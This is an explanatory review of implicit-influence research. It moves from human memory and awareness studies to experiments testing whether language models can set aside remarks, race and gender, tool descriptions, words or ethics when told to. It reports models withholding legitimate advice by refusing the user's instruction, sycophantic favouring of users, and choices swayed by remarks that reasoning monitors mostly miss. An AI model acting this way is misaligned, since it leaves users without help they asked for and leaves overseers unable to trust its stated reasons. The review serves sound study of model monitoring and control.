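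The gap often disappears when the awareness test is better. Lovibond showed people two kinds of picture and followed one kind with an electric shock. Participants moved a pointer throughout to show how strongly they expected a shock, and answered questions at the end. Those who showed no awareness on either measure showed no difference in skin response between the two kinds of picture. Skin response is the usual bodily sign that people have learned to expect a shock.

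Asking questions during the experiment can create the awareness they are supposed to measure. In a study by Baeyens and colleagues on likes and dislikes, some people had to say during learning what they expected to see next. On a later test, they seemed to be aware of 77% of the pairings, compared with 18% among people who had not been asked.

Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning. They agreed that people often learn things they cannot put into words, and thought this mattered in practice, but they doubted that it shows the learning itself was unconscious. Their criteria are demanding, but they accepted that some experiments on unconscious perception had met them.

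### What a dissociation can prove

Many psychologists go further and conclude from amnesia that direct and indirect tests depend on separate memory systems. Their evidence is dissociations between tests. In a single dissociation, a factor affects one test but not another. In a double dissociation, one factor affects only the first test and a second factor affects only the second. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can produce both patterns.

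Two tests can show a double dissociation, where one change affects only the first test and another affects only the second, even if both tests measure the same thing. For example, students might take an easy quiz and a hard quiz that both measure how well they know a book. An extra half-hour of reading could raise their marks on the easy quiz from 60% to 100% but leave their marks on the hard quiz at zero. A lesson from a teacher could then raise their marks on the hard quiz to 50%, while their marks on the easy quiz could not go any higher.

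A single process can move scores on two tests in opposite directions. In the false-fame experiment, for example, better memory for the list of names made people recognise more of them and call fewer of them famous.

State-trace analysis, which Bamber introduced in 1979, is a stricter test. Researchers plot scores on one test against scores on the other, with one point for each condition. If a single underlying quantity determines both scores, and each score only rises or only falls as that quantity increases, the points must lie on a curve that only rises or only falls.

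For example, brief study might give 50% on recognition and 20% on stem completion, and longer study 60% and 30%. If a third study condition gives 70% and 20%, no such curve can pass through all three points. Both scores rise from the first condition to the second, but from the second to the third, completion falls while recognition keeps rising. Dunn and Kirsner call this pattern a reversed association. It would rule out a single quantity even if the tests use different scales, because the argument depends only on the order of the scores.

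The basic amnesia result does not pass this test, because it has only two points, one for the patients and one for healthy people, and a suitable curve can always pass through two points. A more informative comparison adds a third group. *Dissociations among structural-perceptual, lexical-semantic, and event-fact memory systems* (Gabrieli, Keane and colleagues, 1994) reports the same tests in patients with Alzheimer's disease. These patients had poor recall and recognition, like the amnesic patients, but their word-completion priming was also impaired. If recall and recognition were equally poor in the two groups, a single quantity could not explain why only the Alzheimer's patients had impaired priming. A second quantity would be needed, but it might not be a kind of memory, because Alzheimer's disease also affects knowledge of words.

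An effect that reverses between two tasks would be more persuasive, but only if it can be repeated. In 1988, Hayes and Broadbent asked people to make a simulated person friendlier by choosing how friendly to be towards it. Its friendliness depended on the player's latest choice in one version, and on the choice before that in the other. Players could explain the first version well and the second one poorly. When the researchers changed the rule, the change disrupted the second version more if players had nothing else to do, and the first version more if they had to produce random letters or digits at the same time. The extra task seemed to have occupied a conscious system that only the first version needed. Green and Shanks repeated the experiments in 1993 and found neither difference.

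### A model with one memory signal

Berry (2008) extends the signal detection model of recognition, in which people call an item old if the evidence for it is above a threshold, to cover priming as well. Recognition and priming use the same memory strength f, but each adds its own random noise:

Evidence for "old" = f + noise₁

Time to identify the item = b − s × f + noise₂

In the second equation, b is the identification time for an item with zero strength, and s is how much each unit of strength reduces that time. Identification times depend on many things besides memory, such as alertness and hand speed, so the second noise term is usually much larger than the first.

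Suppose studying an item adds 1 unit of strength in healthy people and 0.4 in amnesic patients. Strengths vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the tests add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 for recognition and 3 for priming. Each test's sensitivity is the average difference between studied and new items, divided by the total standard deviation. Recognition sensitivity falls from 0.89 in healthy people to 0.36 in patients, while priming sensitivity falls only from 0.32 to 0.13. With a dozen patients, researchers could easily miss the drop in priming and report that priming was normal.

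The model can also explain why people show priming for items they fail to recognise, even though such priming looks like clear evidence of a separate system. Berry, Shanks and Henson (2008) applied the model to this finding in *A Single-System Account of the Relationship Between Priming, Recognition, and Fluency*. Noise sometimes makes people reject an item whose strength is fairly high. Suppose studied items have an average strength of 1 and new items 0, the strengths and the recognition noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. People will then fail to recognise 36% of the studied items. Those items have an average strength of 0.27, which is still above the average for new items, so people identify them faster than new items.

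*Models of Recognition, Repetition Priming, and Fluency* (Berry, Shanks and colleagues, 2012) compared this model with several alternatives. This model predicted results that a model with two completely independent signals did not, but a model with two partly related signals could also accommodate them. In later work, Berry and Hollins found that priming was larger for items whose original source people remembered correctly, and that it grew with their confidence about the source. Completely independent systems would not produce this link, although related ones could.

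The single-signal account does not easily explain some other results. In 1995, Gabrieli and colleagues described a patient, M.S., who showed the opposite of amnesia, with normal recognition but impaired visual priming. Curtis tested a different single-system model by simulating amnesia in two ways, storing items less accurately in the model and giving healthy people less time to study. Both methods reproduced amnesic patients' impaired recognition and intact priming for briefly flashed words, but neither reproduced the double dissociation that includes patients like M.S. Both only partly reproduced the original amnesia finding, which used word stems, and Curtis counts this as a failure overall.

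Voss and Gonsalves reported in 2010 that studying items for longer improved recognition but reduced priming. In *Does Study Duration Have Opposite Effects on Recognition and Repetition Priming*, Berry, Ward and Shanks (2017) accept that robust evidence of this pattern would count against their model. A single signal could not easily produce the pattern, because a stronger signal should improve both scores.

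Comparing direct and indirect tests can be useful without settling the debate about how many memory systems people have. Even if there is only one signal, an item can affect people's behaviour when they fail to report having seen it. But under the single-signal model, we can't infer from that failure that the effect has a separate, unconscious source.

### Two statistical traps

Researchers often give people an awareness test, keep only those who score at chance, and check whether these "unaware" people still show an indirect effect. Shanks explained in 2017 that this method is flawed because awareness scores depend partly on luck, and people who score at chance have had worse luck than average. Their true awareness is therefore likely to be higher than their score, a statistical effect called regression to the mean.

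Suppose an awareness test has two options per question, and people's true accuracies, meaning the scores they would get on a very long test, have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In a test of 40 questions, luck adds a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. Only 25 / (25 + 60), or 29%, of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people. The best estimate of the true accuracy of someone who scores 50% is therefore 60 − 0.29 × 10, or about 57%, which is above chance. A group of such people would be partly aware, and any indirect effect they showed could come from that awareness.

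For the same reason, the items that people fail to recognise have a higher strength in Berry's model than the responses suggest. A longer test reduces the problem. With 400 questions, the estimate for someone who scores 50% falls to about 52%. Researchers can also give the selected people a second awareness test and judge their awareness only from its results, because the luck that led to their selection will not carry over.

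The other error occurs in experiments that do not select a subset of participants. A typical study flashes a word or picture too briefly for people to see it clearly. People respond slightly faster to a second item if it belongs to the same category, and this difference is statistically significant. When asked directly for the category of the flashed item, they do not score significantly above chance. Meyen and colleagues showed in 2022 that these two results do not establish that the indirect responses contain more information about the item than the direct ones, although researchers have often drawn that conclusion.

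Suppose 20 people each complete 200 trials of the indirect task and respond 10 milliseconds faster on average when the categories match. Each person's times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 80 milliseconds. Across all 4,000 trials, the average difference is about four standard errors above zero, assuming that the effect is the same size in everyone. But a single response time contains very little information about whether the categories matched, and someone who used it to guess would be right only 52.5% of the time.

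Suppose the same people are also right 52.5% of the time on the direct test, but answer only 40 questions each. Their average is 2.5 percentage points above chance with a standard error of about 1.8. Only the indirect result is significant, even though each direct response contains as much information as each indirect one.

To claim an advantage for the indirect test, researchers have to convert both results to the same scale, such as accuracy on a single trial, and then test the difference between them. Meyen and colleagues did this for 15 influential studies and concluded that many of them needed to be reinterpreted.

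## Experiments that tell a language model to set an influence aside

In an exclusion condition, psychologists tell people to keep a studied word out of their answers and count how often they use it anyway. Researchers have similarly told language models to disregard things such as a passing remark, a person's race or the description of a tool. None of these experiments matches the human design exactly, but they test whether an instruction can stop an influence.

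If an influence persists after a model is told to set it aside, the model may lack control over it, may never have adopted the instruction as a goal, or may have reasonably judged the information relevant. A firmer or more specific instruction should help if the model never adopted the first one, but should do little if the model lacks control. If the model judged the information relevant, it should rely most on information that bears on the decision, and it may openly defend doing so.

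### Passing remarks that change an answer

Duzan and Stickland tested seven reasoning models: three Claude 4.5 models, Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b. In one task, a user asked the model to choose between two roughly equal options, such as two flights or two email providers. They first asked five times without extra detail and kept a scenario only if the model made the same choice at least four times. They then added a remark that counted against the usual choice, for example that the email provider the model usually chose apparently lobbied against open-source software.

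The user either mentioned the remark in passing or told the model to pick the other option because of it and to keep this reason out of its reasoning. The share of answers that switched because of a passing remark ranged from 31% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for GLM-4.7. GPT-5, acting as a monitor, then read the chain of thought and judged whether it gave the remark as a reason. The monitor was told which remark to look for but not whether the answer had changed. It detected the influence in 16% of switches after a passing remark and 62% after an instruction.

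Three other tasks used the same comparison. Models rated essays, poems, job candidates and the urgency of medical cases, where the material included details such as a patient mentioning that Mercury was in retrograde. They answered hard multiple-choice questions after seeing examples whose correct answers were all in the same position. They also wrote code with a library of their choice after seeing criticism of the library they usually chose or praise for another. In some runs, the researchers added a general instruction to concentrate on the task. The table shows how often the monitor detected an influence that had changed the answer.

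| Task | Influence left implicit | Model told to act on it | Left implicit, with an instruction to concentrate on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 16% | 62% | 5% |
| Rating | 57% | 68% | 25% |
| Multiple choice | 19% | 60% | not tested |
| Coding | 93% | 94% | 57% |

The gap between 16% and 62% is partly due to what the monitor counted as detecting an influence. It counted cases where a model wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted a particular option, which a model is likely to do whenever a user gives it an instruction. The monitor reported an influence in 39% of cases even when models rejected the instructed option, compared with only 3% after a passing remark that changed nothing.

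Chance also lowers the 16% detection rate a little. If a model makes its usual choice 90% of the time, it will switch in 10% of runs without any influence, and the monitor can't find a remark's effect in those runs. The average switch rate was 43%, so about a quarter of the switches would be due to chance. The detection rate among the rest would be about 21%, which is still low.

### Does the instruction amount to an exclusion condition?

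For the choice between two options, the added instruction was to concentrate on price, timing, convenience and features, and not to get sidetracked by background details. Average switching barely changed, from 42.7% to 42.1%, though in Opus it rose from 31% to 39%. Detection fell to between 2% and 7% in every model.

This resembles an exclusion condition because the instruction tells the model to disregard something that still affects its answer. The models did not ignore the instruction altogether, because it changed their reasoning. In one example without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed an airline's reliability as an advantage after the user had mentioned it. With the instruction, it wrote about how much time each flight left before a meeting and did not mention reliability, but it still chose the airline that the user's remark favoured.

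People in an exclusion condition know exactly which words to avoid, but these models had to work out for themselves which details counted as background. Some of the remarks were clearly relevant, such as those about a hidden $2 fee, three outages in five days and a data breach affecting two million users. A fee is part of the price, so the instruction required the models to take it into account. Other remarks concerned labour violations or animal welfare, and a model could reasonably count these because a user who brings them up may well care about them. The average switch rate combines all these cases with remarks that give less reason to switch, such as one about the age of a product's typical users.

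The test also needs a baseline with the instruction but no remark. Telling a model to focus on price and timing could change some choices by itself, and a baseline without the instruction would make those changes look like effects of the remark. The version in which the user tells the model to act on the remark is not a proper inclusion condition, because the user also says which option to pick, so a model can comply without using the remark. This is a problem for any attempt to calculate deliberate and automatic influence from the two rates.

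The instruction in the rating task was closer to an exclusion instruction, since it told models to judge the work or the symptoms and "set aside extraneous context". Across the seven models, the researchers counted the cases in which a detail significantly shifted a model's ratings by at least half a point on a ten-point scale. They found 481 without the instruction and 415 with it. The count fell from 58 to 32 in Grok 3 Mini but rose from 44 to 54 in gpt-oss-120b. These counts do not show how much individual shifts shrank, because a shift can become much smaller and still pass the threshold. Here too, some details may be relevant to the rating. A grader who learns that an essay's author has a learning disability might deliberately apply a different standard, whereas a patient's belief in astrology should not affect how urgently they need care.

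The coding task gives the clearest evidence on whether models could have kept the remarks from influencing them. Duzan and Stickland tried 11 added instructions, including three about engineering that they labelled weak, medium and strong. Models switched libraries in 45% of runs without an added instruction, 26% with the weak one, 13% with the medium one and 10% with the strong one. Some of the remaining switches were probably due to chance, since a model had to choose the same library only four times out of five to qualify. Models changed libraries 99% of the time when users told them to.

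The remarks' influence on coding was largely deliberate, because models could both produce the effect and withhold most of it. Models also mentioned this influence in their reasoning more often than any other. The researchers did not report a similar range of instructions for the choice between two options, where models mostly did not mention the influence. It could have persisted there because the instruction was vague, because the remarks were relevant or because the models could not control it, and the switch rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

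### When the influence takes several steps to work out

A model can react to a single remark without writing anything about it. To make this harder, the researchers replaced some remarks with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. For example, an airline operated under licence from one company, that company had hired a second, and the second had been fined for withholding overtime pay. A company with an equally bad record appeared near the other option but had no connection to it, so the model had to trace the links to know which option was connected to misconduct.

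Three of the models needed written reasoning to trace chains of six links reliably. They were correct in at least 95% of cases with reasoning and 35 to 48% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could trace six links without written reasoning, so they received chains of 15.

In the choice between two options, detection rose from 12% for the simple versions of these remarks to 51% for the chains. It rose from 6% to 76% in Opus, but only from 31% to 33% in Grok 3 Mini. In the coding task, where detection was already high, it stayed about the same. An influence that depends on written reasoning is therefore more likely to appear in the reasoning, although the monitor still missed about half the switches in the two-option choice. In some of the missed cases, the long block of text may have changed the choice regardless of its content. Only the coding task had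 a control for this, with chains that were just as long but ended in neutral facts.

These detection rates depend on one model's judgement of the reasons another model gives in its reasoning. A person who labelled 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts agreed with it on 88% of them. Most disagreements were over reasoning that discussed a remark and then dismissed it. The researchers also tried other judge models and ways of asking. Even when they counted an influence as detected if any of five monitors found it, the rate in the choice task was 27% for passing remarks, compared with 88% under instruction.

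The monitor read only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, because Anthropic does not provide the full text, and a summary could leave out a mention of the influence. But this cannot explain the low detection rates in general, because the monitor read the full reasoning of gpt-oss-120b and still detected only 10% of its switches in the choice task.

### Instructions that name the influence

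A better exclusion test tells the model which influence to set aside, then compares its decision with the one it would make without that influence. Researchers can't observe what a person would have decided without the information, but they can remove it from a model's prompt and ask again. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and varied the person's race and gender. They also prepared "blinded" versions that mentioned neither.

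The researchers measured each answer in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so one extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blinded answers by 3.85 logits on average. When the researchers told it to ignore race and gender, the difference grew to 4.64. When they asked what it would have decided if it had not known the race and gender, the difference grew to 9.24. The figures for Qwen were 1.34, 2.49 and 5.46.

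These increases are partly a side effect of the instructions, so they don't show that exclusion failed completely. An instruction can make a model more willing to say "yes" to everyone, and the blinded prompts had no such instructions. In another version, the researchers put a redacted copy of the scenario into the conversation and told the model to consider only that copy. Race and gender no longer predicted the answers, yet GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.25 logits away from the blinded ones. Most of that distance must have come from something other than bias towards particular groups. Adding the same instruction to the blinded prompt would give a fairer baseline.

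The differences between groups are better evidence, because everyone in a comparison gets the same instruction. The instructions reduced these differences but did not remove them, and both models still favoured Black people. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

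Overcorrection also appeared in a second experiment, where the models took sides in 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. The researchers swapped which side they presented as the user's and kept the rest of the text the same. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher when the position was the user's. After an instruction not to favour the user, its support was 5.94 logits lower when the position was the user's. Qwen's preference for the user fell from 16.1 logits but stayed above 11 under every instruction.

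A model would not overshoot if it ignored the instruction or treated the user's identity as relevant. GPT-4.1 apparently acted on the instruction without an accurate estimate of how strongly the information had influenced it. Qwen's result is harder to interpret, because a small model may follow such instructions poorly. Both models had to answer in a single word, so the experiment does not show whether written reasoning would help.

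Christian and Mazor then gave each model the answer of a blinded copy of itself. Both models mostly adopted it, and their answers moved closer to the blinded ones. This suggests much of the original failure came from not knowing what the blinded answer would be. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor read this gap as a sign that the model sometimes favoured the user knowingly. The result does not establish this, because the model could still see which side was the user's while deciding whether to accept the copy's answer, and the same uncontrolled preference could have affected that decision too.

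Pretending not to know something is also difficult when the knowledge comes from training. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports mixed success with telling models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall reduced leaks of later knowledge, but warns that such prompts cannot guarantee real forgetting.

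### A reset tool that resets nothing

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested an influence with no bearing on the task. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each action, they had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could use a tool whose description said that it cleared their internal state and returned them to a neutral baseline, but the tool only returned a message saying that the reset was complete.

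On average, the ratings dropped by 1.17 points between a model's use of the tool and its next action. After a neutral tool that reported the system's status, they dropped by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model. The ratings are outputs like any others, and the experiment does not depend on whether models feel anything.

Szeider then added an instruction to rate only the progress of the task, and explained that words such as "strain" and "baseline" in the tool's description were cosmetic. The four models responded differently:

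| Model | Change in rating without the instruction | Change with the instruction | Uses of the tool with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −2.41 | 45 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.12 | 187 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.48 (not significant) | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | no data | 0 |

The figure for Gemini is unstable because one of its ten runs supplied 17 of the 45 observations and showed almost no effect. The simple average over all 45 is −1.71. Neither Gemini's result nor Grok's differed significantly from the result without the instruction.

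Part of Grok's drop may be regression to the mean, since models choose when to use a tool and may do so when their ratings are unusually high. Grok's ratings fell by 0.57 after the neutral tool, about half the drop that remained under the instruction. Szeider did not test the neutral tool with the instruction, so the results don't provide an exact figure to subtract from that drop.

Relevance probably doesn't explain this, because the instruction specified what the ratings should reflect and the task had not progressed. Without the instruction, a model could reasonably have believed the tool's description, since it had no obvious way to check whether its state had changed. With the instruction, it had two conflicting statements about the tool and may have given the description more weight. Grok and Gemini both used the tool more often after being told that the language was cosmetic (Grok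 187 times, up from 159, and Gemini 45, up from 29). This suggests that they never fully accepted the instruction, though it applied to the ratings and did not forbid them to use the tool. Opus never used the tool, so the experiment can't show whether it could have kept the description out of its ratings.

Szeider suggests several ways the description could affect the ratings. A model may infer what the experimenter expects, or report relief to stay consistent with having chosen a relief tool. The description may also change the model's internal state, which the model then reports accurately, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. The ratings are consistent with all of these explanations. For Gemini and Grok, one explicit instruction failed, but others might work.

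### Keeping a word out of the text

An instruction not to mention something is easier to follow than an instruction not to let it influence an answer. In people, trying to suppress a thought can even backfire, an effect called rebound. Wegner and colleagues found in 1987 that people who tried not to think of a white bear could end up thinking about it more.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in models. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, for example, to describe an arctic environment. Depending on the condition, they added nothing, told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, told it not to allude to a large white arctic mammal, or forbade an unrelated concept such as flowers. They tested 17 concepts. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations.

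The model named the concept in 48% of outputs when told to include it and in 10% when the prompt did not mention it. When the model was told not to mention the concept, the reported rate was zero, but the researchers excluded outputs that broke this instruction. They analysed 375 outputs for this condition and 408 for the one with no added instruction. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the real rate was about 8%, not much lower than the 10% with no instruction.

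In the remaining outputs, the concept was absent from the text but still easy to read from the activations. In one analysis of activations at words related to the concept, the average probe score in a middle layer was 0.83 when the model had to avoid the concept, 0.90 when it had to include it and 0.26 when the prompt did not mention it. Much of this is unsurprising, because "do not mention white bear" puts "white bear" into the input. At layer 0, before the model has done any real processing, the score was already 0.80 under both instructions. The concept was also readable when the prompt described it without naming it, but a good description conveys the concept too.

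Exclusion can succeed even when the forbidden concept is still readable in the model's internal states. People who reject a studied word in an exclusion condition do so because they remember it, and a model probably also has to represent a forbidden word to avoid it. Testing whether a model can weaken this representation on request requires separate experiments on controlling internal states.

The signal was also weaker overall when the model avoided a concept than when it mentioned one, so the experiment did not show rebound, which would require the reverse. One exception was at the last word of the prompt in an early layer, where the score was 0.67 for avoiding the concept and 0.37 for including it. But prompts that did not bring up the concept scored 0.39, about the same as for including it, so the probe probably did not measure the concept well there.

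Telling the model to avoid a concept made its output slightly more similar in meaning to that concept, raising the average similarity from 0.273 to 0.285. The increase was statistically significant, but it was only a tenth of the increase from telling the model to include the concept. Texts written under the unrelated ban were slightly more similar still, at 0.297, which suggests that any prohibition might produce the shift. That comparison is flawed, however, because 12% of the texts in the unrelated condition named the concept and the researchers had not removed them. They would need to treat all the conditions alike to find out whether the shift is specific to the forbidden concept.

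Even a specific shift would not mean that the model had disobeyed. Models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care, but the instruction ruled out only a term, and these related subjects suited the contexts in the prompts. To test whether a model can control the influence, the researchers would have to tell it to write as though the concept had never come up.

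Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report rebound, in which forbidding a word makes it more likely. They told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured how likely the model was to produce the word next. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. But a word can become more likely because it appeared recently, and the same pattern might follow an instruction to use it. To show rebound, the experiment would need to include a prompt that mentions the word equally recently without forbidding it. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, were base models with no training to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, which has such training, showed little rebound or the opposite effect.

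### Leaving ethics out of an answer

Sometimes a model fails to exclude something because it objects to the instruction. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, asked six models for practical help with 100 mildly questionable situations, then repeated each request with an instruction to leave out ethical considerations. In one situation, the user had missed an important deadline and harmed their team, and in the second version they asked only for advice on damage control and self-protection. The five models that had not written a response labelled it by majority vote.

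Without the instruction to set ethics aside, between 1% and 14% of each model's responses were free of ethical considerations. With it, the figure ranged from 65% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 96% for Qwen3.7-Max, so all six models could keep ethics out of most of their answers. In the most obvious failures, the model openly resisted the instruction. Opus objected but still gave the advice in 17% of cases, and in another 8% it rejected the instruction and withheld the advice. For GPT-5, the figures were 5% and 16%. The other four models resisted once in 400 responses. A count of responses that included ethics would treat these cases as failures of control, even though the model had said why it was not complying.

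A few answers put ethical concerns into strategic language, for example by recommending honesty because it protects the user's reputation. These answers might reflect an influence that the model failed to exclude, but such advice can also be good strategy. The judges often disagreed about which compliant answers belonged in this group, so its size is uncertain.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the six models whose responses included its reasoning. It never resisted the instruction in its answers or objected to it in its reasoning. In 83 of its 100 chains of thought, it acknowledged the ethical consideration and set it aside, and in the other 17 it did not mention it. In some of the 83, it only noted that the user wanted to leave ethics out, so the count does not show that it weighed the ethical question each time.

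The labels also describe only the text of the answers, so they can't show what shaped the advice. A model could avoid mentioning ethics and still recommend a more honest plan than it would have if ethics had played no part. Christian and Mazor could test for the influence of race and gender by deleting that information from the prompt and comparing the answers. Deleting a sentence would not remove ethical considerations in the same way, because they also come from the model's training.

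## What the inclusion and exclusion equations would require of a model

When an influence persists after a model is told to set it aside, the exclusion rate alone does not show how much of the influence the model could have controlled, so process dissociation also needs an inclusion rate. Six searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that had applied the full procedure to an unverbalised influence in a language model. The searches did not cover the wider web, medical databases or discussion forums, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

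### The nearest existing studies

Researchers have used process dissociation on people who talk to models. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with versions of GPT-4o that argued either for following moral rules or for the best overall outcome. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act had the best outcome, so rules and outcomes favoured different answers. In the other half, both counted against the harm. These halves serve as the exclusion and inclusion conditions respectively, and the equations are used to estimate separately how strongly people lean towards rules and towards outcomes. In the first experiment, with 124 people, each version strengthened only the leaning it argued for, and the effect was still present two weeks later. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) also studied people, and fitted a multinomial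 model to their memory of what they had created with AI.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, applied a related method to models' own moral choices, using a questionnaire that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a preference for doing nothing. Each of six models became more willing to accept harm for the greater good after discussing dilemmas with copies of itself. People do this in groups because they become more sensitive to consequences, but some of the models became less sensitive to norms instead. The questionnaire includes no instructions to use or avoid anything, so it cannot show which of these sensitivities a model can control.

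*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compared repetition priming in base and instruction-tuned models. When the researchers removed the model's earlier responses from the context, repetition still helped base models but interfered with instruction-tuned ones. Disabling the parts of the model that look up earlier occurrences sharply reduced priming only in the base models. An automatic effect found in a base model may therefore be absent or different in the instruction-tuned version, and only that version can follow inclusion and exclusion instructions.

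### A design for one influence

Suppose a user asks a model to recommend one of ten similar email providers. Much earlier in the conversation, the user passed on praise for one of them, the target. A researcher wants to know how much this praise influences the recommendation when the model is not deliberately using it.

The researcher writes three versions of the request. The plain version does not mention the remark. The inclusion version asks for the provider that the user praised, or the first suitable one if the model cannot find any praise. The exclusion version asks for a suitable provider that the user did not praise. The researcher runs each version with and without the remark, and each of the ten providers is the target equally often. Without the remark, the model will therefore pick the target 10% of the time on average, whichever providers it prefers.

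Only the plain version can show whether the influence is unverbalised, because the other two mention the praise and the model will naturally discuss it in its reasoning.

The researcher also has to check that the model understands the instructions. One way is to put the praise directly before the request, where the model can hardly miss it. A model that understands should then pick the target almost every time under inclusion and almost never under exclusion. Asking the model to repeat the instructions is a weaker check, since it could repeat them and then not follow them.

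These invented results show the calculation:

| Condition | How often the model picks the target (invented) |
|---|---|
| No remark | 10% |
| Remark, inclusion | 72% |
| Remark, exclusion | 12% |

C is .72 − .12, or .60, and A is .12 / .40, or .30. When control fails, the model picks the target 30% of the time, 20 percentage points above the baseline. The exclusion rate is only 2 points above the baseline, so a researcher who looked only at that rate would conclude that the remark had almost no automatic effect.

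With 400 independent runs in each condition, the estimate of A would have a standard error of about .03. Repeating one scenario 400 times would not be enough, because the result might not hold for other scenarios. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of cognitive biases, Kraishan (2026) collected 12,350 answers but had only five scenarios for each bias, and therefore treated the five scenario averages, not the individual answers, as the independent evidence when testing each bias.

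Adding runs in which the user criticises the target would also help. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models from five families to make choices such as which of two groups of people to save. They compared a baseline with a cue that favoured one group and a matching cue that favoured the other. Across three tests, the cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the baseline changed them by 1.1 to 2.5 points. But in the test about saving people, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue. If praise attracts the model in some scenarios of the email example and repels it in others, averaging them could bring A back to 10% and hide both effects.

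### When the model disobeys

The equations assume that a model follows the exclusion instruction whenever it can. Suppose C is .5 and A is .2. The inclusion rate is .5 + .5 × .2, or .6, and if the model always followed the instruction when it could, the exclusion rate E would be .5 × .2, or .1. Now suppose the model follows the instruction on only 80% of the runs where it could. On the other 20%, it finds the praise and recommends the target anyway, perhaps because it treats the praise as a sign of what the user wants. That adds .5 × .2, or .1, so E rises to .2. The formulas then give C = .4 and A = .2 / .6, or .33.

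The remark's automatic effect has not changed, but with a baseline of 10% it now appears to be 23 percentage points instead of 10. Overcautious people, by contrast, make A look too small.

If the check with the praise next to the request shows that the model obeys the exclusion instruction 80% of the time, the researcher can divide I − E by .8 to get the correct C of .5. The inclusion equation then gives the correct A of .2. This correction works only if the model obeys the instruction just as often when the praise is much further back.

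Models may follow an instruction only partly. *CounterCount* (2026) asked models to count things in images digitally altered so that the usual number was wrong. Telling them to count only what they saw raised their average accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, to 53.8%. People scored about 98% with or without the instruction. The models' remaining errors could come from poor vision, from expectations they could not suppress, or from giving the instruction too little weight.

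The equations also use a single C for both conditions, but recommending a praised provider and avoiding one may be different skills. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) tested whether models could answer from one perspective while leaving out others. Even when GPT-5 had the relevant facts, explicit instructions on what to exclude raised its precision score only from 48.8 to 52.3. More reasoning effort slightly lowered its precision. The paper concludes that inclusion and exclusion are "decoupled capabilities". If control succeeds 80% of the time under inclusion but 50% under exclusion, and A is .2, then I is .84 and E is .10. The formulas would then estimate A as .10 / .26, or .38, almost twice the true value.

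A further difficulty is that most experiments tell models to ignore an influence, while the equations describe avoiding a response. A model that successfully avoids the target never picks it, but a model that successfully ignores the praise still picks the target at the baseline rate, B. The exclusion equation then becomes:

E = C × B + (1 − C)A

With C = .6, A = .3 and B = .1, E is .18 instead of .12, and the original formulas would give A = .39. To recover the true values, the researcher has to calculate C as (I − E) / (1 − B) and then get A from the inclusion equation. Ignoring is also harder than avoiding, because the model has to work out what it would have recommended without the praise. GPT-4.1 often got this wrong when Christian and Mazor told it to ignore race and gender. If a model overcorrects in this way, E falls below what successful control would produce, and the formulas overstate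 C.

### Whether the two processes are separate

Guessing can distort the estimates in models as it does in people, and the researcher can measure it in the runs without a remark. Rotating the target keeps the average guessing rate at 10% under every instruction, so the researcher has to check each provider separately. For example, an instruction might make the model choose the best-known provider more often and the others less often.

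Changing the instruction also changes the model's input, so C and A may differ between conditions. Putting the instruction after the remark removes part of this problem, because later text cannot change earlier activations, so the model processes the remark the same way in both conditions. The instruction can still change how later positions use the remark. Keeping the two instructions the same length, with only a word or two different, would limit other effects of the wording.

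Dependence between the processes is harder to remove. Praise that stands out in the conversation is probably both easier for a model to find on purpose and more likely to sway it automatically, so C and A would rise together across scenarios. A researcher can run each scenario repeatedly, estimate C and A for each one, and then average the estimates, which removes the error from pooling different scenarios. But the researcher still can't tell whether deliberate and automatic influences tend to occur on the same runs of a scenario. If they do, the formula underestimates A, as it does for people.

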